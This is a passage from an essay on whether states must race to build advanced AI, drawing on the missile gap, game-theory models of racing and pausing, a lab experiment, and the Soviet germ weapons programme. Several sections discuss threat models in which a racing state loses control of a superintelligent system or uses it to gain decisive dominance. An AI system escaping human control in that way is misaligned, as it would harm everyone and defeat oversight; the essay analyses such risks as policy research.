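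By then the project had another purpose, since the bomb could be used against Japan. In 1943 Vannevar Bush had already told President Roosevelt that the emphasis of the programme would shift if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany. Belfield is most troubled that neither sprint stopped when the facts became known, in 1944 for the first and 1961 for the second. People who start a project for one reason tend to find other reasons to continue it. An estimate of a sprint's risks should therefore include the chance that nobody will be able to end it.

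### How the belief can make itself true

The calculation above treats the rival's plans as fixed, but the rival can change them in response to what it sees. If one country speeds up because it wrongly believes another is racing, the second can feel threatened and speed up too, a pattern known as the security dilemma. The first country's spies then correctly report that the rival is racing. The rival's response hides the original mistake, because anyone who looks now will find a real programme.

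The rival's reaction can change the best decision. In the example, if the chance that Germany is building a bomb is 30 per cent, the expected loss is 30 from waiting and 20 from sprinting, so sprinting is better. But if Germany is not racing, a sprint may provoke it into an arms race, which adds a loss of 40. If the chance of provoking it is 50 per cent, the expected loss from sprinting rises to 20 + (0.7 × 0.5 × 40) = 34, and waiting becomes better. Germany in 1942 is a poor example of this, since it knew little about the American project and was losing the means to respond. The reaction matters much more in a long peacetime rivalry where each side can see roughly what the other is spending.

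The missile gap fits that description. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, wanted to match the new American missile force to the Soviet one, so inflated forecasts of Soviet missiles raised the number he planned to build. John Gresham says that the commander of the American bombers pressed for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times as many as the country eventually built.

In the autumn of 1961 American officials knew that Khrushchev had been bluffing, but revealing that they knew carried a risk. According to a history republished by Weapons and Warfare, they worried that the news would look threatening and set off a Soviet effort to catch up. A senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced it anyway on October 21. Belfield thinks the speech humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

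The Americans probably did not cause all of the Soviet missile build-up, because the Soviets had begun urgent work on their second generation of missiles in about 1958, when the American force barely existed. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme of the 1970s is a clearer case of one side reacting to what it believed the other was doing. Moscow expanded it partly because it wrongly assumed that the Americans were also cheating on the ban on such weapons.

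### China and the AI race

American officials now talk about AI much as their predecessors talked about missiles. In June 2026, Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* played clips in which the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was "trailing substantially", and the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the fear to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology companies soon found the threat useful. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting work on facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors.

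China is certainly developing advanced AI, but it is harder to tell whether it is doing so faster, or with less care, because of the Americans. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, examines six reasons people give for thinking China is catching up or winning. Three are about inputs (talent, electricity and data) and three are about results (commercial success, the use of openly published models, and the spread of AI through the economy). She thinks that most have little to do with progress at the frontier and that many rest on bad information.

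Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, though people point to well-known researchers who have gone home to China. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and electricity can't make up for the advanced chips that China lacks. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of the text on the web, so laboratories in both countries begin by training on much the same material. Most recent gains come from later training that needs specialised data, and China's industry for supplying it is young.

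Her figures on talent are incomplete because they follow only researchers who had already moved to America. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and that a growing share of them stay there to work. Her case on electricity is stronger. Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, counts electricity among China's advantages but names chipmaking machines as a main bottleneck.

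Qian's larger claim is that no lead ever feels big enough. People in Washington told her that the United States should get further ahead so that it could slow down safely, but when she asked how far, nobody had a clear answer. She expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against slowing down. Her evidence comes from conversations and the general direction of policy, so it can't show that no lead would ever satisfy anyone. She is right, though, that a policy of widening the lead needs a stopping point. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, at least offers a rule, which is to slow down by no more than the size of the lead, but he also wants the lead to be as large as possible.

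Even if Qian is right on every point, she has mostly shown that China is behind. But the Soviet Union was also behind in 1961, and it was building missiles as fast as it sensibly could. Finding out whether China is racing requires looking at what its companies and government are trying to do.

Chinese AI companies sounded modest at a meeting in Beijing in January 2026. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese firm overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. In ChinaTalk's translation, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Yao said that Chinese researchers still preferred safer problems, such as methods that others had already proved. But by June, Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, was promising a model by the end of the year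 that would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose ability to find weaknesses in software had alarmed the White House. Tang made this promise to Elon Musk on social media, and it may deserve about as much trust as Khrushchev's claim that the Soviet Union was turning out missiles like sausages.

The Chinese government's stated priority is getting people to use AI. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of a Foreign Policy article, describes an August 2025 plan for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, although nobody seems sure what the percentages measure. The article suggests that Washington is measuring the wrong thing and that China may be in a different race. This closely parallels 1961, when the United States learned that the Soviet Union had built few of the intercontinental missiles it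 feared and many more medium-range ones.

China's openness is better evidence of whether it is racing than its plans are. Most leading Chinese companies publish their best models for anyone to download, which would make little sense if China were seeking a military monopoly. The state has also been willing to slow its companies down. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, Chinese firms held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules and approved the first releases. A government that thought it was in a desperate race would be unlikely to allow that delay, though China's may not have thought it was in a race in 2023.

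The best argument that the race is real is that Chinese companies competing for customers will build stronger models as fast as their chips allow. If the Americans stopped, these companies would eventually pass them, whether or not anyone in Beijing wants world domination. They are already close. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026, though The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) notes that it had slipped to ninth by September. It reached third even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power as China. On September 8, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If the charge is true, these firms are working hard to keep up.

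Beijing has also shown no interest in slowing down. When Amodei urged American companies to pace their work, the state newspaper China Daily called his appeal a "self-serving bid for profit". In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer says that China takes the risks seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

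This is strong evidence that China would keep going if the United States slowed down. There is much less evidence of a secret national sprint, which would be hard to hide completely. Belfield suggests watching for top researchers who suddenly stop publishing, and tracking government spending and the location of large computing centres. China has few advanced chips, so a sprint would probably have to take them from ordinary businesses, even though the government wants those businesses to use AI.

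Some signs, however, will be ambiguous. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July 2026 Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Xi Jinping called that month for AI to remain under human control, and such limits could be a sensible way to keep a dangerous hacking tool from spreading, but to Washington they would also look very much like the start of a sprint.

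## Whether rational rivals have to race

Even when a rival really is building a technology, whether racing is the best reply depends on how good or bad each outcome would be, including a race that ends in an accident harming everyone. People who hold the strategic-necessity view usually assume that racing is the best reply. Game theory can test this assumption because solving a game requires specifying what each outcome is worth.

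### A race between two equal states

This example uses invented numbers. Two equally capable states each decide whether to race towards a powerful technology or to pause. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses to a safe winner gets 0. If both pause, each gets 0.5. A state that races alone always wins, and if both race, each has an even chance. Racing can cause a disaster, in which each state loses C. The chance of disaster is 15 per cent if one state races and 25 per cent if both do.

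The table gives the average result for one of the states.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| State races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.375 − 0.25C |

A lone racer avoids disaster 85 per cent of the time, which gives the 0.85. If both race, they avoid disaster 75 per cent of the time and each then wins half the time, which gives 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

If the rival pauses, racing is better when 0.85 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, or when C is below 0.35 ÷ 0.15, which is about 2.33. If the rival races, racing is better when 0.375 − 0.25C is more than −0.15C, or when C is below 0.375 ÷ 0.10, which is 3.75.

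When C is below 2.33, racing is therefore best whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If C is 1, for example, both states race and get 0.125 each, although each would have got 0.5 if both had paused.

When C is between 2.33 and 3.75, the states are in an assurance game: each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Each state's best choice then depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. If C is 3, pausing is better by 0.10 when the rival pauses and worse by 0.075 when the rival races, so a state should pause if it thinks the rival is at least 43 per cent likely to do so. If C is 2.5, that threshold rises to 83 per cent.

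When C is above 3.75, each state should pause even if it knows the other is racing. It will lose the race, but racing too would add 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that it fears more than losing.

### Moral judgement as an input

C measures how bad a disaster would be compared with winning or losing. That depends on whose harm counts, so no intelligence agency can discover the value of C. Suppose a president who considers only American citizens puts C at 2. Giving some weight to people in other countries might raise it to 3, and giving some to future generations might raise it to 4. With the same rival and the same technology, the president would race in the first case, pause if the rival did in the second, and pause regardless in the third.

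So moral judgements are already part of the strategic calculation, which is a serious problem for the strategic-necessity view. A president who says strategy leaves no choice has usually put a low value on C, perhaps without noticing.

Moral judgement can also make racing more attractive. Someone who thinks the rival's victory would bring lasting tyranny might value a safe loss at −1 instead of 0. If a mutual pause is still worth 0.5, the lower threshold stays at 2.33 but the upper one rises from 3.75 to 8.5. This person has as much reason as before to pause alongside the rival, but much less reason to pause alone.

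The game leaves out moral views that do not weigh outcomes. Fermi and Rabi called the hydrogen bomb evil in any light, and someone who thinks a weapon is simply forbidden will not build it just because C is 2 rather than 3.

### More rivals and better information

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early model of a race to powerful AI. Several teams compete, and each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 per cent. When μ is small, capability matters little and a team can gain a lot by taking fewer precautions.

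Teams also differ in how much they mind losing. This is their enmity, which runs from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would want to change its own.

Its formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
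|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity raises the danger here, and adding teams usually does too. But when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

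Surprisingly, teams in the model take fewer precautions when they know each other's capabilities. The leader then sets its safety level at the size of its lead divided by its enmity towards its rivals. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a rival it hates (an enmity of 1) therefore takes only 30 per cent of the possible precautions. A team that does not know how close its rivals are has less reason to cut precautions so deeply.

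A reliable spy would still have been very useful in 1942, but only because the spy could have reported that Germany was not racing. The model assumes that every team is racing, so teams can learn only how close the others are. Finding out whether a rival is racing can calm a race, but governments that try to do so will often also learn how far the rival has got, which may speed the race up.

### When safety rules help

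A race can go badly even if the competitors are not perfectly rational. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. Some always take precautions, some never do, and some start carefully and then copy what their opponent did last. Precautions cost money and slow a developer down, but skipping them risks a setback that wipes out the developer's winnings.

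When the final prize is close and very large, the results depend on how many times as fast careless developers work, *s*, and on their risk of a setback, *p*. Suppose careless developers work 1.5 times as fast. If everyone is careless, each earns 1.5 × (1 − *p*) times as much per round as if everyone were careful, so everyone is better off being careful when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, or 33 per cent. But careless developers beat careful ones to the prize, so carelessness still spreads whenever *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 per cent.

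Between 33 and 78 per cent, developers become careless in a way that leaves them all worse off, and safety rules would help. Above 78 per cent, they learn to be careful without rules. Below 33 per cent, the model implies that rules do harm, because the speed is worth the risk. When the prize is far away, everyday earnings matter more and careful strategies do better. Han and colleagues find that a regulator may then sometimes need to encourage risk-taking.

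These conclusions depend on the model's definition of welfare as the developers' average gain. Han and colleagues get the same boundaries when a setback also hurts the other developers in the race. But if a setback also killed bystanders, a regulator who counted those deaths would want precautions to start at a risk below 33 per cent. The model can show when developers who each pursue their own interests end up worse off as a group, but it is a poor guide to their obligations to everyone else.

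In the original model, any developer might compete with any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the developers into networks where a few have many connections and most have few. Carelessness became much less common, both when the prize was close and when it was distant. A regular grid, where every developer had the same number of neighbours, made almost no difference. Regulators might therefore be able to influence a whole industry through a handful of well-connected companies. The result is of little help with a race between two superpowers, because neither can have more connections than the other.

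### Whether a race to superintelligence defeats itself

Advocates of racing believe that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if these beliefs are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

If American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. The United States could avoid this only if China did not understand the danger, did not know about the project, or expected to win the race. But the argument for racing assumes that China understands the danger. A project of that size would be hard to hide, and if China expected to win, it might be right.

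A system powerful enough to defeat a superpower would also be very dangerous to lose control of. To give a decisive lead, it would have to improve too fast for rivals to catch up, and control would be hardest to keep during such fast improvement. The people who controlled the system could also use it at home as well as abroad. An American government that raced to protect democracy might, by winning, give a few people more power than any constitution could restrain.

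Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than one in nine. This explains why they think even imperfect checks on compliance could be enough.

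But this result depends mostly on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth 3, a state would need to think its rival was more likely than not to hold back before holding back itself. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state would go ahead. Suppose the United States thinks its own project has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival will choose the 10 per cent risk, even though it threatens humanity. It would stop only if the chance of a Chinese superintelligence fell below 10 per cent.

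*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a related argument, without a formal model, that a country that starts a race may be overtaken, set off a war, or lose control of what it builds. The first two risks also applied to past arms races, but the third is new.

They discuss war more hesitantly than Katzke and Futerman do. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two countries could each believe they were ahead and go to war expecting to win. Taiwan makes many of the world's advanced chips, which would make a crisis there more dangerous. But leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would be reluctant to bomb a nuclear-armed country's data centres over something that looks harmless. This weakens the claim that racing defeats itself, because a rival who does not believe in superintelligence has no reason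 to start a war to prevent it.

Advocates of racing reply that a country should get ahead first so that it can slow down safely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in 2024. Rendall and colleagues object that this would work only if China let the United States get that far ahead and the American government then wanted to use its lead for safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals.

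### Four possible worlds

The most detailed of these models of a race between two states is in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that no journal has yet reviewed. The paper examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban.

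Each state either races, with a 15 per cent risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. Pausing does not mean giving up the technology for good, and if both states pause, one of them still eventually wins. The result depends on four variables:

- how far one state is ahead of the other
- how much better it is to win than to lose, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
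- how bad a disaster would be compared with the benefit of winning safely
- how uncertain the technology is, and so how often the state that is behind wins anyway.

These produce four possible worlds. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, they play an assurance game. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the state behind it races.

The formulas in the appendix give the following results for two equal states. C has the same meaning as in the invented example.

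| | Both race if C is below | Both pause regardless if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner takes 0.7, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Uncertainty makes pausing more attractive because it makes cutting corners less useful. A state that races against an equal rival that has paused wins 82 per cent of the time when uncertainty is low, but only 68 per cent when it is higher.

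Subversion is perhaps the most relevant to a country that is ahead. The model measures the lead on the same scale as speed, and a racer gains 0.15 by cutting corners. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low. The leader can then pause and still win 62 per cent of the time against a racing rival, so it prefers to pause once C is above about 1.4. The rival keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, it is rational for the leader to pause even though the rival keeps racing.

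The upper threshold of 8.9 is much higher than the 3.75 in the invented example, mainly because Roussel and colleagues' model assumes that only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. If only one of two equal states races and uncertainty is low, the racer has an 82 per cent chance of winning and, if it wins, a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster, so the overall risk is about 12 per cent. If both race, the risk rises only to 15 per cent. In the model, a state facing a racing rival therefore adds little danger by racing too. Nobody knows whether a second racer would greatly increase the danger, perhaps by making both sides hurry, but if it did, each state would have more reason to stay out.

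### Whether the winner takes everything

A race is much less worth winning if the winner gets only a temporary lead. Many advocates of racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of mental work, expect it to bring a decisive strategic advantage. That is a lead big enough to let one country dominate all the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that building AGI first would be enough to secure this advantage.

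Their main argument is about the size of the gap. Imagine that AI improves through thirty levels. A country at level 30 could perhaps dominate one at level 15, but this does not mean it could dominate one at level 29. If AI improves in many small steps, a country needs a long lead, and several things make a long lead hard to keep:

- Spies can steal a model. On a scale of five levels of computer security, AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would stop the best-funded government hackers.
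- Rivals can train their own models on a better model's answers, which makes catching up cheaper than leading.
- A government that is about to lose can sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.
- Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and factories take time to build, however clever the software.

The strongest argument for racing is that AI might speed up AI research. Each generation would help to build the next, so a lead of a few months could quickly become enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this might happen, but reply that such fast progress would make it harder to keep control of AI, and a country that has lost control of its AI has no advantage over anyone. This is a good reply to someone who wants to win, but it does little to reassure anyone worried that the rival will keep control.

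Even a long lead might not be decisive against a country with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat these methods even if a superintelligence designed them. Nobody can test either claim yet, but a government can fear a rival's decisive advantage without being sure the rival would gain one. Most governments would take a rival's success very seriously if it had even a 10 per cent chance of ending their country's independence.

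Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use simple payoffs to show how their objections change the game. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone racer gets 4, mutual restraint gives each side 3, mutual racing gives each 2, and a lone pauser gets 0. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers, and the lone racer's payoff to 3 because the advantage may not be decisive. They say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy.

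This is true only in the strict sense. If the rival pauses, racing and pausing now both give 3. If the rival races, racing gives 1 and pausing gives 0. Racing is therefore never worse than pausing and sometimes better, so a cautious government would still race. Their case for restraint also needs their claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race, which the security dilemma makes plausible. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race either way, the case that defenders of strategic necessity care about most, because they think this certainty is unrealistic.

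They also answer the argument that safety research needs more advanced AI to study. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next arrives. Dung also co-wrote the papers led by Roussel and Rendall, so the three papers are not independent judgements that racing is a mistake.

### Guessed payoffs and divided governments

In all the models, rational rivals do not always have to race, but a government cannot use the models to work out which game it is in. In the invented example, changing the risk of disaster from 15 and 25 per cent to 5 and 10 per cent moves both thresholds to 9. The assurance game disappears, and two states with C at 3 that could have trusted each other are now in a prisoner's dilemma. No experiment could show which pair of numbers is right for superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per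 cent on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely and have never seen the technology they are asked about.

The same change shows that safety research makes a mutual pause harder to sustain, because it makes racing less frightening. Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share ways of keeping AI under control, as the United States shared technology for preventing unauthorised nuclear launches with the Soviet Union. If two countries are going to race anyway, this is clearly good, since with C at 3 the average result of a mutual race rises from −0.375 to 0.15. But that is still less than the 0.5 each would have got from a mutual pause.

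States are also not unified actors, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. American presidential elections come every four years, and a party may gain votes from a race that harms the country over twenty years. Companies want revenue, and armed services want budgets. A country can therefore race even when a pause would serve it better, or stay out of a race because its politicians cannot agree on funding.

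Leaders also act on the risk they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is rising, and cite open letters from experts, opinion polls and the declaration that twenty-eight countries signed at the British AI safety summit in 2023. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024 and concerns researchers, the public and earlier governments. We cannot infer the current president's value of C from a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans say AI threatens humanity. Xi Jinping's may be different, and each has to guess the other's.

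### People who play at racing

Experiments and war games can at least show how people behave in a race. *Intelligence Rising*, a war game first developed in 2018, lets players explore possible futures of AI and is meant to teach them about its catastrophic risks. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. The lessons come from structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators. They have watched more people play through a simulated race than almost anyone, but their impressions don't establish how often players raced or why. A game designed to teach people about catastrophe may also make players more careful than they would be in office.

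*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which paired participants chose repeatedly between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate reward. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

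Unsafe choices also raised the risk of a setback for players who won or tied. For someone who always chose Unsafe, that risk reached 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but players in the 90 per cent group chose Unsafe about as often as those in the 60 per cent group. A separate test of how much risk people liked to take did not predict their choices either.

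The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players responded to each other. In the fullest analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent had chosen it. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048) and is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out first-round choices. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect of being behind seems to disappear or even reverse. The rules also gave losing players a selfish reason to take risks, because only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback. Someone far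 behind could choose Unsafe with almost no risk of a setback, so the choice doesn't necessarily show that they feared falling behind.

Every participant was also in a race, so the experiment cannot show how much more carefully they would have behaved without a competitor. A setback harmed only the player who caused it, so nobody had to decide how much other people's safety was worth. The experiment therefore did not test the moral part of C. But it does cast doubt on the idea that competitors carefully weigh the danger before they race, because the players hardly distinguished between a 60 and a 90 per cent risk and paid much more attention to what the other player had just done.

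## What has held back weapons and dual-use research

Governments decide how to handle technologies that can kill foreigners as well as their own people, so their records can be used to test what that laboratory experiment could not. The most useful cases are those where a technology offered a real advantage and a rival was already pursuing it. In each case, it helps to compare what decision-makers said in private with what they said in public, to look for other explanations of their restraint, and to ask whether anyone could verify that restraint and whether it lasted.

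### Nixon gives up germ weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. The United States had a working arsenal, including more than 200 pounds of anthrax, and had tested live germs over the Pacific. The Soviet Union had run its own programme since 1928. The U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an official list of the papers behind the decision, includes a CIA briefing on Soviet chemical and biological warfare for a National Security Council meeting a week before his announcement. Nixon therefore had good reason to think a rival was pursuing these weapons.

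Public criticism, sharpened by the Vietnam War, started the review that led to Nixon's decision to end U.S. biological warfare programs. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, reproduces an April 1969 memorandum in which the secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, asked for an immediate study because he expected the criticism to grow. The arguments that reached Nixon were mostly about whether the weapons were useful. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, gave his former colleague Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, papers arguing that the weapons were risky and of limited use. According to Cross (2021), Meselson thought it foolish to develop them when the United States already had hydrogen bombs.

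The president's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, also urged Kissinger to give them up. He had made a similar argument against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and lost.

In public Nixon sounded more like a moralist, warning that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". The next day he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have done this. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs.

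The weapons Nixon kept are the best evidence of his reasons. Wampler writes that Nixon also ended the offensive chemical programme, but *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the National Security Council's secret order, kept chemical weapons to deter other countries and retaliate against them. Nixon also exempted tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. Chemical and biological weapons faced similar moral objections, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of both in war. The most likely reason he treated them differently is that soldiers thought chemical weapons were more useful in battle.

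This comparison suggests that moral objection alone would not have stopped a weapon the armed forces wanted. It still helped to some extent, because a nearly useless weapon can stay in an arsenal for decades if nobody in power has a reason to question it. The American germ programme had lasted about 25 years before public criticism gave Laird a reason to question it.

The weapons also seemed less obviously useless then than they do now. In 1964 a retired general who had run the American programme claimed that spraying brucellosis, a disease that causes fever, over the Soviet Union could stop a Soviet attack on Western Europe. If Nixon's advisers had believed him, they could have used the same facts about the Soviet programme to argue for keeping the weapons.

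The restraint was incomplete. The order allowed research into "offensive aspects" of germs where defence required it, which left a lot to the researchers' judgement. In 1975, a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock in violation of the ban, including 100 grams of anthrax and some smallpox. But no evidence has emerged that the United States rebuilt its arsenal, even after it learned what the Soviet Union had been doing.

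### A treaty without inspectors

In 1969 Britain, which had already quietly given up its own biological weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet programme at the University of Maryland, told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that the British draft banned research and provided for inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators took both provisions out. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. China refused to sign at first and called the treaty a sham.

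At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its germ weapons programme. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, some of which could have begun making thousands of tons of weapons within a year of an order. A nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat did much of the work. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, defected in 1992. His book *Biohazard* describes stocks of hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox, for use against the United States and its allies. Leitenberg doubts the claim about the United States, because he found no Soviet delivery system that could have reached any part of the continental United States except Alaska. He thinks the targets were probably in Europe and China.

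Even inspectors would have had trouble uncovering this programme. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, only 30 of the 4,200 employees had clearance to know that the work was offensive, according to slides from CISSM (2013), Leitenberg's research centre. An inspector who interviewed fifty employees at random would have had about a 30 per cent chance of meeting at least one of them. Others had probably guessed, though. Igor Domaradsky, a senior scientist in the programme, said that only a very naive person could have failed to understand what the work was for.

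The programme stayed hidden until one of its institute directors defected to Britain in October 1989. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about it but repeatedly denied it to Western leaders. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted it in 1992 and promised to end it. But Russian negotiators obstructed the visits they had agreed to, and when Leitenberg testified in 2014, three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

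### Why Moscow cheated

There is some basis for the common claim that the Soviet Union cheated because it thought the United States was cheating too. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret American programme was continuing. They hoped to mislead Soviet scientists and did not tell the rest of the government. The government stopped the operation in mid-1971, months before the Soviet decision. Soviet military scientists later heard from their superiors that the United States was doing the same work and that their job was to defend the motherland.

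Leitenberg nevertheless concludes that the deception did not affect the decision. Senior Soviet officials and scientists told him nothing to suggest that it had, and the Central Committee papers he obtained never mention it. The papers are weak evidence on this point because they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the 1971 decision. The interviews are better evidence, but the people who made the decision may have had reasons they did not share.

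Leitenberg's book with Raymond Zilinskas gives the deception a slightly larger role. According to the summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the deception "may have reinforced" a belief the Soviets already held. Both conclusions could be right, since a belief can make scientists more comfortable with their work without having caused their government to order it. Wampler suggests that revelations such as the CIA's hidden stock also motivated the Soviets, but these came out more than three years after the expansion began, so they can only have helped to keep it going.

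The CISSM slides offer two other explanations. One is that the Americans had stopped, which gave the Soviet Union a chance to get ahead. The other is that four leading scientists wanted money for molecular genetics, a field in which the country was weak, and told the Central Committee in 1971 that the field could produce better weapons. The defence ministry was unenthusiastic about the new programme and partly continued with older methods.

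These explanations have different implications for the next treaty. If Moscow acted from fear, the two countries were in an assurance game, and inspections showing that the Americans had stopped might have ended the programme. If Moscow saw an opportunity, the situation was closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and unilateral American restraint invited it to take advantage. If scientists mainly wanted funding, neither game fits, because the programme served people inside the state better than it served the state. The evidence favours some mixture of the last two, though Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they could not settle the question.

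### What each side takes from the case

People who hold the strategic-necessity view can fairly say that the United States gave up a weapon it did not need and that its rival used the ban as cover. Trager (2022) supports the first point in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*. He argues that powerful states found it easier to ban germ weapons because they valued them less than their other weapons, which also made checking compliance seem less important. States later gave the chemical weapons treaty an inspection system because they thought gas was more effective on the battlefield than germ weapons.

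The same view has trouble explaining what the Soviet Union did. The Soviets also had hydrogen bombs, their germ weapons could not reach most of the United States, and the United States had ended its own germ weapons programme. The Soviets still built one of the largest programmes of this kind, though they had little strategic reason to.

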